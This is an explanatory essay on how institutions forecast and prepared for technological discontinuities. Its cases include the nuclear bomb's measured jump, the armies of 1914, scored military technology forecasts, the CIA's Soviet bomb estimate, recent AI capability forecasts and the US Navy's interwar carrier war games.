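# How militaries and central banks have planned for expected technological discontinuities

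## What a technological discontinuity is, and what planning for one involves

Armed forces, central banks and financial regulators depend on technologies whose progress they do not control. Occasionally one of these technologies changes abruptly enough to disrupt the way they work. Such a change is a technological discontinuity, and institutions have often seen one coming. General staffs before 1914 knew about the machine gun. The US Navy of the 1920s expected aircraft to matter at sea without knowing how much, and in the 1990s banks and governments knew that many computers would misread the year 2000. Institutions have prepared by making forecasts, running experiments, consulting panels of experts, replacing old systems, and holding war games, which are simulated conflicts in which human players make opposing decisions under rules and umpires. These methods help to the extent that they improve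 preparedness, which is how well an institution can act when the change comes. An institution can predict a change correctly and still be unprepared for it, or be prepared for a change it did not predict correctly.

### Measuring the jump

A technological discontinuity is a jump in what a technology can do that is large compared with its earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts, a research group, collected historical cases of such jumps to judge whether artificial intelligence was likely to advance in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump by how many years sooner the improvement arrived than it would have on the old trend.

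Once someone has chosen a metric and found its history, the size of a discontinuity is simple to calculate. Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the record had been rising by two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and anything above that large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point falls outside it. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* points out that, because the elapsed time is subtracted, the method records no discontinuity when a metric stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress at once.

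Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a technological discontinuity. Explosives are usually compared by their relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT needed to match one unit of weight of the explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, from early gunpowder to the best chemical explosives of the 1940s, the factor rose from about 0.5 to about 2. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of around 4,500. Explosive power tends to grow exponentially, so it makes sense to measure progress in doublings. Grace (2015) counted fewer than two doublings in the 1,100 years before the bomb and more than eleven with the bomb itself. At the earlier rate of roughly 600 years per doubling, eleven doublings would have taken between 6,000 and 7,000 years. Grace first estimated 6,000 years, and AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gives a later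 figure of about 7,000.

The size of the atomic bomb's discontinuity depends on the trend one assumes. An exponential that leaves out early gunpowder gives more than three thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, while a straight line through the same figures gives about three million, which is a good reason not to take the number too literally. The choice of metric matters even more. Measured by explosive power per dollar, the bomb may have been no advance at all. AI Impacts estimated that an early plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to make (in 2014 dollars), or $111,000 once the cost of the wartime project is spread over the first nine bombs. TNT itself, at 1920 prices, cost about $10,400 a ton. The comparison is rough, because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. But a treasury official and an air force planner in 1945 could reasonably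 have disagreed about whether the bomb was a discontinuity.

Jumps of this size are uncommon. AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that ten events had produced a large and robust discontinuity in at least one of them. Since the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, these figures are at best an upper bound on how often jumps occur. Another finding in Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, may be more useful to planners, though the paper presents it as a quick observation that needs checking. Fifteen of the trends had at some point changed their rate of progress sharply, and in fourteen of those the change coincided with a discontinuity. If this holds up, an institution that has just absorbed a jump should expect more fast progress.

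### What planners know: the date, the kind, or neither

The size of a discontinuity matters less to planners than how much anyone knows about it beforehand. Sometimes the date is certain, as it was with the year 2000 computer problem. More often, planners know the kind of change but can only guess at the date. For example, *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) describes a widespread belief that quantum computers able to break present-day encryption will eventually be built. Similarly, American officials knew that the Soviet Union would develop an atomic bomb, but its first test, in August 1949, came years earlier than their intelligence estimates had predicted (at least five, by Langan Riekhof and Lin's count).

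A careful observer can sometimes predict a discontinuity's size and rough timing. Grace notes that a ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean, at about 7,000 knots for the Atlantic. Rockets were improving faster than aeroplanes. Anyone following both trends could have worked out that the first rocket with enough range would also be many times faster than any bomber, and could have made a fair guess at when it would arrive.

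Sometimes planners know neither what kind of discontinuity to expect nor when it will come. Nobody could have planned for a fission bomb in any detail before fission was discovered in 1938. The first detonation came less than seven years later, as AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* notes.

It also matters who knows about a coming change. The Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in 2025 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers, who had been reading the Chinese papers. Langan Riekhof and Lin attribute the difference to how seldom officials talked to researchers. The research community knew what kind of change to expect, while much of the government knew neither the kind nor the date, though the evidence was public.

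How planners prepare for a discontinuity depends on what they know about it and on lead time, the time between deciding on a preparation and having it ready. If they know the date for certain, they count back from it to decide when to start. If they know only what kind of change is coming, they can either start at once, and perhaps pay for years of idle readiness, or choose a trigger, an observable event that will set off the planned action. A trigger is useful only if it comes before the change by at least the lead time. If they know neither the date nor the kind of change, only general preparations help, such as spare capacity, reserves and people used to improvising.

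### From forecast to action

Preparing for a discontinuity takes four steps. The first is to forecast a change, and the second is to turn the forecast into a plan that states what the institution would do. The third is to test the plan with a trial, a game or a calculation, and the fourth is for the institution to act on the result by buying, building, training or reorganising. Preparation can fail at any step, and a good forecast doesn't prevent failures in the later ones.

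The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, concluded that forecasting is seldom the main problem. Its report *Capability Surprise* (2009) lists eighteen episodes that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite weapon. In nearly every one, someone had foreseen the event, but decision-makers had failed to choose which warnings to act on and how far to go. The Board gives the example of Albert Einstein's 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible and that Germany might build one. Roosevelt initially had the matter studied, at $6,000 a year, and the Board estimates that the country lost two years as a result.

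The Board reached this finding a little too easily, because it started from surprises that had happened and looked back for people who had predicted them. Among hundreds of predictions, at least one will nearly always turn out to have been right. The Board itself says that many of the warnings did not stand out from others that seemed equally valid, and planners can hardly use a forecast they cannot tell from its rivals. This objection does not apply to the Einstein case, since that warning was specific, came from an eminent source and reached the president.

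In another case on the same list, Soviet submarines became much quieter with the help of foreign technology. The United States did not detect the transfer, but by the Board's account it was still prepared because it had anticipated quieter submarines in general.

### The armies of 1914

The European armies that went to war in August 1914 show that a correct forecast can help an institution prepare, but only up to a point. In *Tomorrow's Army*, Echevarria (1998) disputes the familiar account that these armies were led by conservative officers who despised new weapons and clung to the tactics of a vanishing social class until they faced machine guns in battle. He names Alfred Vagts's history of militarism and John Ellis's social history of the machine gun among the books that represent this view.

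Before the First World War, officers recognised in their journals, manuals and reports that magazine rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery had widened the "deadly zone", the ground that a defender's fire could sweep, to a thousand metres or more. Many expected battles to resemble sieges. They foresaw the trench stalemate and tried to avoid it.

The plan rested on the assumption that if the attacker could gather enough firepower at the decisive point, the defenders would be beaten down and the infantry could cross. The infantry regulations of Britain, France, Germany and the United States all prescribed some version of this, with small groups advancing in short rushes under cover while guns and rifles concentrated their fire on the point of assault. The assumption was plausible but wrong, and armies that held it had little reason to develop the means they turned out to need for getting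 through a defence many lines deep and advancing beyond it.

Testing did not expose the mistake. Every European army held large annual manoeuvres, but these involved a few corps at most and no live fire, so they could not test the effect of real firepower, which was the point in doubt. Armies also sent observers to foreign wars, but the evidence there was mixed. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, many Japanese attacks succeeded when they had enough support from heavy artillery and machine guns, which seemed to confirm the mistaken view. Differences in terrain, training and equipment gave observers further reasons to discount contrary evidence.

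Action required money, and spending on guns and munitions left little for alternatives. In Germany the General Staff wanted a larger army and the War Ministry a smaller, more reliable one, and the army bill of 1912–13 satisfied neither. Colonel Erich Ludendorff, who headed the General Staff's mobilisation section, demanded 300,000 more recruits and was posted to command a regiment.

Echevarria's own explanation is that change was too fast, too broad and too irregular for the armies to keep up with. Western armies revised their doctrine twice as many times in the last quarter of the nineteenth century as in the previous 75 years, and new weapons still arrived faster than staffs could fit them into it. The technologies also depended on one another. Between 1901 and 1904, the US Army could not choose a standard machine gun until it had chosen a new rifle and its ammunition. Small improvements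 in mountings, cartridges and field glasses together made the machine gun deadly at longer ranges than anyone had expected.

The pace of change is a persuasive explanation of why armies absorbed new weapons badly, but a less persuasive one of why they all made the same bet. Echevarria dates the problem of the deadly zone to the middle of the nineteenth century, so the armies had some fifty years to fund a second answer, and pace alone cannot explain why they did not. Part of the reason is that, as Echevarria himself notes, officers regarded a war of attrition as an unacceptable outcome, a failure of arms or of generalship. The older explanation, that officers were stupid, is probably right to the extent that this professional prejudice shaped which possibilities they were willing to plan for.

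Planners have since tried to guard against this kind of error in their methods. In assumption-based planning, developed at the RAND Corporation, they list the assumptions a plan depends on, identify the vulnerable ones, and name "signposts" that would show an assumption failing. They then prepare actions to protect each vulnerable assumption and actions to limit the damage if it fails. Echevarria thinks well of the method but doubts that it would have saved the armies of 1914. The wars they had observed provided no clear signpost, and the two kinds of action would have competed for the same budget.

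### Why preparedness is hard to judge

A general staff may wait decades between major wars. Officers with combat experience retire in the meantime, and the first full trial of the plan is the war itself. Murray (2014), in an *Introduction* to adaptation in war, cites the historian Michael Howard's view that armed forces inevitably get the next war wrong, mostly for reasons beyond their control, so much depends on how quickly they notice. Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, found that they usually try to impose their prewar ideas on the fighting and adapt only after great losses. Central banks, by contrast, operate payment systems every working day. Faults show up within hours, and staff can rehearse a changeover at a weekend and check the results on Monday. Financial crises, however, are rare and each differs from the last, so a central bank planning for one is about as badly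 placed as a general staff.

Even after a discontinuity, it is difficult to say whether preparation helped, because there is seldom a comparison case. For example, the major armies of 1914 had all trusted in firepower, so there was no similar army that had planned differently to compare them with.

Hindsight makes good forecasts look easier to recognize than they were. Before the First World War, the Polish banker Ivan Bloch predicted that the next great conflict would be a deadlock of entrenched armies. The generals expected much the same battlefield, though Bloch now looks like a prophet they ignored. They disagreed with his view that states would therefore give up war, and they were right. H. G. Wells, another celebrated amateur, wrote in 1902 that aeroplanes would not fly until about 1950. An officer choosing between civilian visionaries in 1905 could not have known which of them later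 readers would remember.

A successful precaution can be hard to tell from a false alarm. If engineers repair computers for the year 2000 and little breaks on 1 January, the repairs may have worked or may never have been needed. Inquiries usually follow disasters, so the written record is weighted towards failure. A partial success can also mislead. The Defense Science Board lists the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center as an episode that the United States treated as a "win" and drew the wrong lessons from, discounting the danger that led to the attacks of September 2001.

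Planning can still be judged, but more by what an institution already had and how fast it could get more than by outcomes. Those things can be counted, sometimes before the event. Between 1904 and 1914 the manufacturer Vickers supplied the British army with about eleven machine guns a year. In the first months of the First World War it supplied twelve a week. The factory could increase production more than fiftyfold once it had the orders, and the British army had known for at least a decade what the gun could do.

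## Long-range technology forecasts and their record

A major American weapons programme takes about two decades to go from concept to first working unit, and the science behind it often takes another ten years or more. Armed forces therefore have to forecast what technology will be able to do twenty or thirty years ahead. Many of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

### How to score an old forecast

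The scorer first extracts a checkable claim from the forecast. "Information will matter more in war" is too vague, but "mortar rounds will be precision guided by 2020" is specific enough. The scorer then judges whether the event happened. This requires a rule for what counts, because a technology may exist as a laboratory demonstration, a tested prototype, a few units in the field or standard equipment. Finally, the scorer measures the error in the date.

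Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, called a forecast successful if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. The horizon is the number of years between the forecast and the predicted event, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2010 had a window from 2004 to 2016, while a one-year forecast had to be right to within four months. About 38% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with 14% of those with longer horizons. The long-range forecasts did worse even though their wider windows seem to make the test easier.

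### What the 76% means

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more positive result. Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti was its director. They searched for 1990s publications that described the military technology of 2020 and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, papers from an Army study, and a novel by an Army intelligence officer, Ralph Peters. They thought Andrew Krepinevich's 1992 assessment of the coming revolution in precision weapons was prescient, but left it out because it gave no date.

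These sources yielded 81 statements about ground warfare. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Accuracy was 81% if a statement counted as correct when it scored at least 0.5, and 89% if it counted when it pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, reported the figure to NATO planners as "76% or better", depending on the definition of accuracy.

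A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built a system that passed its tests, sold one, or operated one experimentally. Kott and Perconti defend this rule by arguing that whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and wars as well as on technology. The rule is reasonable for someone who manages research, but a single experimental system tells a general much less about what the enemy will have in quantity.

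Some of the claims were also very safe, such as that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, or that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces, which JSTARS radar aircraft had already done in the Gulf War of 1991. Some contradicted each other. Peters predicted that an aircraft would carry an electromagnetic gun by 2020, while O'Hanlon predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would, so one of the two was very likely to be right.

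Judging how much of the 76% was foresight requires a baseline, such as the score of someone in 1995 who predicted that everything then under development would work by 2020. Kott and Perconti do not provide one, but they cite a smaller study in which chance is easy to calculate. In 1981 a panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the predictions (72%) had turned out right, compared with about nine expected from tossing a coin.

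The choice of judges raises another doubt, because all ten worked for the US Army, which pays for the kind of research that the paper recommends planning with forecasts. When the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those they considered most expert. However, they also made the test harder for the forecasters by turning statements that something was possible if research went well into flat predictions. They consider the study's most serious limitation to be that it did not count the technologies that had appeared by 2020 without anyone forecasting them, which are the ones that matter most to a planner worried about surprise.

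The difference between kinds of technology is more robust than the overall figure. Statements about sensors, networks, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, against 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar gap in the hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" before the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of them good and timely. About 80% of those in computers and communications were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. Albright attributes the gap to trends already visible in 1967, when computing power was rising and its cost was falling.

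### Whether and when

The 76% and the 14% conflict less than they seem to, because Kott and Perconti mostly measured whether something would happen, while Fye and colleagues measured whether it would happen on time. Suppose a forecaster said in 1996 that soldiers would have palm-sized drones in 2020, and they had them by 2010. Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as entirely true, but it would fail the 30% rule because the drones came about three years before the window opened.

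Fye and colleagues found the same distinction in their data. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts had the highest share of events that happened at all. They concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The errors in the dates ran about equally in both directions.

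Expertise may not help much even in predicting whether a technology will arrive. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from those fifty years with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and specialists did no better in their own subjects than non-specialists. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, which is a problem for planners, who mostly have to prepare for the effects.

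If quantitative methods predict dates better, planners might rely on trends. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, fitted one to seven centuries of direct-fire weapons, from archers to tanks. The energy a system could direct at a target, per unit of time and per unit of its own mass, doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years afterwards. Kott argues that disruptive technologies keep such curves smooth, because each one takes over as its predecessor levels off. That may be so over centuries, but a jump worth two decades of progress, the length of an entire weapons programme, is hardly visible on a chart of seven hundred years.

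### The Soviet atomic bomb

American officials knew that a Soviet atomic bomb was coming, but not when. On 1 July 1949 a committee from the CIA, the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August, nearly four years before the most probable date. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more.

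*How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb to a single paragraph that its Office of Reports and Estimates wrote in October 1946, which put the bomb between 1950 and 1953. Soviet secrecy left the analysts little direct evidence, so they relied on what they knew about uranium supplies and the American project's timetable. Prewar geological surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the supply elsewhere. In June 1947 the analysts believed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, as the Americans had had in December 1942. The Americans had exploded a bomb 31 months after reaching that stage, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and treated January 1950 as the earliest possible date.

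US intelligence analysts thought a shortage of ore and a Western embargo on equipment would delay the Soviet atomic bomb beyond the earlier estimate, so over the following year they settled on mid-1953 as the probable date. Steury observes that the analysts' projections became more precise and less accurate.

The American timetable was a better guide than the estimate the analysts derived from it. The first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, and adding the American interval of 31 months gives July 1949, about a month before the test. The analysts counted from a date six months too late and then assumed that the Soviets would take longer than the Americans had. Steury is more critical of the timetable because it left out the Soviets' advantages: captured German scientists, spies, published American reports, and the knowledge that a bomb would work. Burr (2009) estimates that intelligence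 on the American project saved the Soviets a year or two, but poorer ore and an economy wrecked by the war seem to have roughly offset these advantages.

The analysts also had evidence that their uranium figures were wrong. In December 1946 a chemical engineer near Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that a plant there was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made between three and five tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was extracting uranium metal from ore, and the shipments were enough to produce perhaps 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this implied two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets couldn't be running them because the surveys showed too little ore. The surveys had missed deposits in the Urals that the Soviets were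 already mining.

By July 1949 the committee had better intelligence, but much of it was misleading. In a State Department memorandum written to accompany the estimate, R. Gordon Arneson reported definite proof that the Soviets were producing heavy water on a large scale. He wrote that they could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they relied only on heavy-water reactors, and that there were not "even low grade rumors" of the pure graphite that the other main type of reactor required. In fact the plutonium in the August bomb came from a graphite reactor. Arneson did warn that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor, and that the Soviets seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. The committee used this evidence to support the earliest date but left the probable date at 1953.

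Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told a congressional committee in October that the estimate had been wrong by only a few months. He was counting from the earliest date in the estimate, and the chairman then read out the most probable one. A forecast with two dates is hard to score because the forecaster can later cite whichever was closer.

The United States was at least prepared to detect the test. In September 1947 General Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, had ordered the air force to build a system for detecting foreign nuclear tests, although intelligence analysts thought a Soviet test was years away. By the spring of 1949 weather aircraft were routinely carrying filters for radioactive dust, and on 3 September one of them picked up debris from the test on a flight from Japan to Alaska. On 20 September Vannevar Bush and other experts sent the air force their conclusions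 on the evidence. The same day, CIA analysts issued a paper repeating that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953.

### Optimism about new weapons

Within a decade American estimates erred the other way, crediting the Soviet Union with a missile lead it did not have. Countries also tend to overestimate their own future weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, a 2026 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, collects American examples. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said that engineers had solved all the major problems of the Nike-X missile defence system. The government opened one site of the system that succeeded Nike-X in 1975 and closed it within months. An air force secretary suggested that the airborne laser, meant to shoot down missiles from a Boeing 747, might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The Pentagon mothballed it in 2011.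 The Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a gun that used electromagnetic force instead of explosive. It cancelled the gun in 2021 because the barrels wore out too quickly, the gun fired too slowly and ships could not supply enough power.

Some of the causes are psychological. A programme usually exists because early results were good, so the first evidence officials see is favourable, and people who want a firm answer quickly tend to stick with their first impression. People also demand stronger evidence for unwelcome news than for welcome news. The planning fallacy leads them to estimate cost and time from the best case for their own project and to ignore how similar projects went.

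Organisational pressures also encourage optimism. Programme managers compete for money, and a candid report of problems could end their project. The American military also prizes a "can-do" attitude. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a planned network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before cancelling it. RAND researchers found that its managers had felt a duty to stay positive. Outsiders can't tell whether a manager who sounds hopeful believes it. In either case, the article's remedies are early technical reviews by independent experts and decision points that release money only when the technology has reached a set level of maturity.

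Most of the cases were selected as failures, so they do not show how often optimism is mistaken, and some of the boldest quotations come from companies selling the weapons. As a rough check, Kott and Perconti's scores averaged 0.50 for weapons aimed directly at a visible target, a category that includes lasers and electromagnetic guns. This was the lowest average of their seven categories. However, Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts in general ran late as often as early. The optimism plausibly comes mainly from people with a stake in the weapon. O'Hanlon, who was not selling electromagnetic guns, correctly predicted that no aircraft or ground vehicle would carry one.

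Early scepticism can be just as wrong. In 1977 government auditors criticised the satellite navigation system that became GPS because its intended users had not formally established a need for it. Receivers still weighed eight kilograms during the Gulf War, but nearly every American military vehicle and aircraft now depends on the system.

### Forecasts of AI

Recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too cautious. In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. The table lists some of the misses.

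| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
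| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | apparently September 2026, with hundreds of other open problems solved by October |

Todd, who had been more bullish than most, gives two reasons for these errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. Todd had also read test scores on the wrong scale. These scores follow a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

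The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. The actual score was 40.7%, though the same forecasters underestimated progress on a test of hacking skill by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of extremely fast progress, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most of the misses in the table depended on whether the faster trend would continue, so they are closer to one large error than to five independent ones.

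Forecasts of AI's effects did better. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little change in national output or employment by now. Wise found the reverse for earlier technologies. However, predicting no large effect within two years is much easier than predicting the eventual effect.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AI to have a larger impact than it had expected nine months earlier. The panel's forecast changed in less time than an annual defence budget covers, but equipment that a defence department orders on the basis of such a forecast may take twenty years to arrive.

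## War games and fleet exercises: the US Navy and the aircraft carrier

A navy that cannot forecast a technology's performance well can still assume plausible figures for it, use them in war games, and correct them as it learns more. The US Navy did this with aircraft between the world wars. It had no aircraft carrier at the end of the First World War, and in 1922 one of its commanders, Jackson, wrote in *Employment and Tactics of Aircraft in Naval Warfare* that ideas about how to use aircraft had hardly "crystallized". By 1944 carriers were the core of the fleet.

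The navy developed its ideas in a cycle of war games and fleet exercises. Officers at the Naval War College, the navy's school for experienced officers in Newport, Rhode Island, played the games with miniature ships, and the fleet tried out ideas at sea in large exercises called Fleet Problems. The college advised the General Board, the senior officers who recommended ship designs to the Secretary of the Navy, and revised its game rules as reports came in from the fleet. Nofi (2010), in *To train the fleet for war*, examined all twenty-one Fleet Problems and found that the fleet often explored questions at sea that had come up in the games, and vice versa.

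### Rules for aircraft that did not exist

Admiral William Sims returned to the Naval War College as its president in 1919 and almost immediately ordered rules for aircraft in its war games. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman 2017), an official history of the games, describes the 1923 version of these rules. The navy's only carrier in 1923 was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship on which an aircraft first landed at sea in October 1922. Its first two full-sized carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, entered service late in 1927.

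The staff assigned numerical values to these ships and their aircraft anyway. A fighter could take off every 15 seconds and a torpedo bomber every minute. Aircraft could land every two minutes, with a 5% chance of a wreck each time, and an aircraft had a 4% chance of never returning to the ship. The largest carriers could survive twelve hits from 14-inch shells, but two 100-pound bombs or ten 25-pound bombs would destroy the flight deck, leaving the ship afloat but useless.

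Umpires settled each move with these figures and an element of chance. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a discussion among historians of the games, Jon Scott Logel of the Naval War College says the most elaborate gunnery rules took 57 minutes of calculation for three minutes of play. The staff kept revising the rules for aircraft. They lowered the odds of a bomb hitting its target as trials showed how hard it was to hit a manoeuvring ship, and from 1926 they used the performance of the navy's actual aircraft. Even in 1935 Ernest King, head of the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, warned that the rules rested partly on opinion, because no navy had really tested aircraft in war.

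Students played both sides, with the United States as Blue, Japan as Orange and Britain as Red. According to Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, there were more than 300 games between the wars. About 150 dealt with strategy, and all but nine of those concerned a war with Japan.

### The convoy game and the Langley

In January and February 1924, students played a war game over a convoy carrying oil and other supplies from Guam to a Blue fleet in the Philippines. Each side had one carrier, and Blue had additional fighters on its battleships and 19 tankers. Orange's main plan was a night torpedo attack on the convoy, but both commanders soon decided that control of the air came first and targeted each other's carrier.

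Orange kept its carrier far from its other ships and sent out unarmed scouts as decoys, which most of the Blue fighters learned to ignore. Three Orange strikes on the Blue carrier failed. On the second day Blue found the Orange carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit and destroyed the flight deck, so the Orange aircraft in the air had nowhere to land. Blue had also lost 17 fighters, which ran out of fuel and came down in the sea because they could not land quickly enough after driving off a strike.

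Blue's air commander was almost certainly Captain Joseph Reeves, who until then had shown no special interest in aviation. In 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft, mainly the eight on the *Langley*. He gave the pilots a questionnaire known as the "Thousand and One Questions" and told them that the ship would soon carry fourteen aircraft, and later more.

Landing was the bottleneck because the crew took each aircraft down to the hangar before the next one could come in. Reeves had them push it to the front of the flight deck instead, where a wire barrier protected the parked aircraft from the next one to land. In December 1925 the *Langley* took 35 minutes to recover and stow ten aircraft, a time then considered excellent. By August 1926 each landing took 90 seconds.

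The time between landings limits how many aircraft a carrier can operate, because the last one in the queue must land before its fuel runs out. With two hours of fuel, the limit is 34 aircraft at the *Langley*'s old pace of one landing every three and a half minutes, 60 at one every two minutes, and 80 at one every 90 seconds. Pilots disliked the change because they now had to land in a space that ended in a barrier with parked aircraft behind it, and accidents were frequent. But the navy adopted the method on all its carriers, and the college wrote it into the rules, which by 1933 allowed a landing every 30 seconds. Other navies counted only the aircraft that fitted in the hangar, which is why three American carriers at the Battle of Midway in 1942 had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

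Friedman argues that the games inspired Reeves. The timing fits, and Reeves solved the problem that had caused Blue to lose its 17 fighters. However, there is no record of what Reeves thought of the games, and any officer with an eight-aircraft carrier and two much larger ones on order might have looked for a way to land aircraft faster.

### Gunfire and pulses

Naval officers already had a way to calculate the value of superior numbers in a gun battle. According to *'A Fundamental Weapon'* (Horwood and Price, 2021), the American admiral Bradley Fiske had worked out the cumulative effect of battleship fire before the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the better-known square law during the First World War. The law assumes that every ship can fire at any enemy ship and that all ships destroy the enemy at the same steady rate. If one side has A ships and the other has B, each side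 loses ships at a rate proportional to the size of the other, so A² − B² stays constant throughout the battle.

Suppose three ships fight two. The constant is 9 − 4 = 5, so when the smaller side is gone, the larger has the square root of 5, or about 2.2 ships' worth of strength left. The larger side does so well because it has more guns and each of its ships receives less fire. A head start helps the smaller side only a little. If the two ships destroy half a ship before the three reply, the constant is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25, and the larger side still wins with one and a half ships' worth of strength left.

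Carriers attack in pulses, each launching a large part of its aircraft together so that their bombs all fall within minutes. Suppose that one carrier's strike can disable one enemy carrier, and that a side with two carriers faces a side with three. If the smaller side finds the enemy and strikes first, it disables two of the three carriers before they can reply. The third can then disable one of the smaller side's carriers, and the other disables it in return. If both sides strike at the same time, the larger side wins with one carrier left. Finding the enemy and striking first can therefore matter more than having more ships.

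This depends on how destructive a strike is. If fighters and anti-aircraft guns limit each carrier's strike to disabling half a carrier, two carriers that strike first still lose to three. It was never clear from the games how good the defence would be. Friedman found their results ambiguous on whether fighters could protect a carrier, and Rear Admiral Harris Laning, then president of the college, wrote in the early 1930s that nobody could be sure what aircraft would achieve until the navy knew the effects of anti-aircraft fire and air combat.

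The war games repeatedly showed that a carrier might get only one strike. In a game for the class of 1925, two large American carriers met six small British ones that together carried about as many aircraft. The Americans did twice as much bombing and disabled four carriers, but the British disabled both American carriers and controlled the air with their remaining two. A large flight deck was as easy to wreck as a small one, so the number of decks mattered as well as the number of aircraft.

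Midway followed the pattern of the worked example. American aircraft hit three of the four Japanese carriers in quick succession. The fourth disabled one of the three American carriers before being destroyed by aircraft from the others.

### The raid on the Panama Canal

In January 1929 the fleet tried a full-scale surprise carrier strike in Fleet Problem IX. A Black force had to disable the Panama Canal and a Blue force had to defend it, each with one of the big new carriers. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* describes how Admiral William Pratt, Black's commander and a former president of the War College, planned to approach by a roundabout route with battleships and destroyers. The budget did not cover enough fuel to bring all the destroyers. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, proposed sending only the *Saratoga* and one cruiser, at high speed, and Pratt agreed.

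The *Saratoga* launched about 70 aircraft before dawn on 26 January, 140 miles from the canal. They achieved complete surprise and attacked two sets of locks at about seven o'clock, and the umpires ruled both destroyed. Black lost no aircraft to the defenders, though several ran short of fuel and had to land and surrender. Soon afterwards Blue battleships found the *Saratoga* in fog and "sank" her, and then a Blue submarine "sank" her again. The day before, Black battleships had emerged from a squall close to Blue's carrier, the *Lexington*, and opened fire while she was launching aircraft. Under the rules she should have sunk, but the umpires wanted to keep her in the exercise, so they ruled her damaged and slowed to 18 knots.

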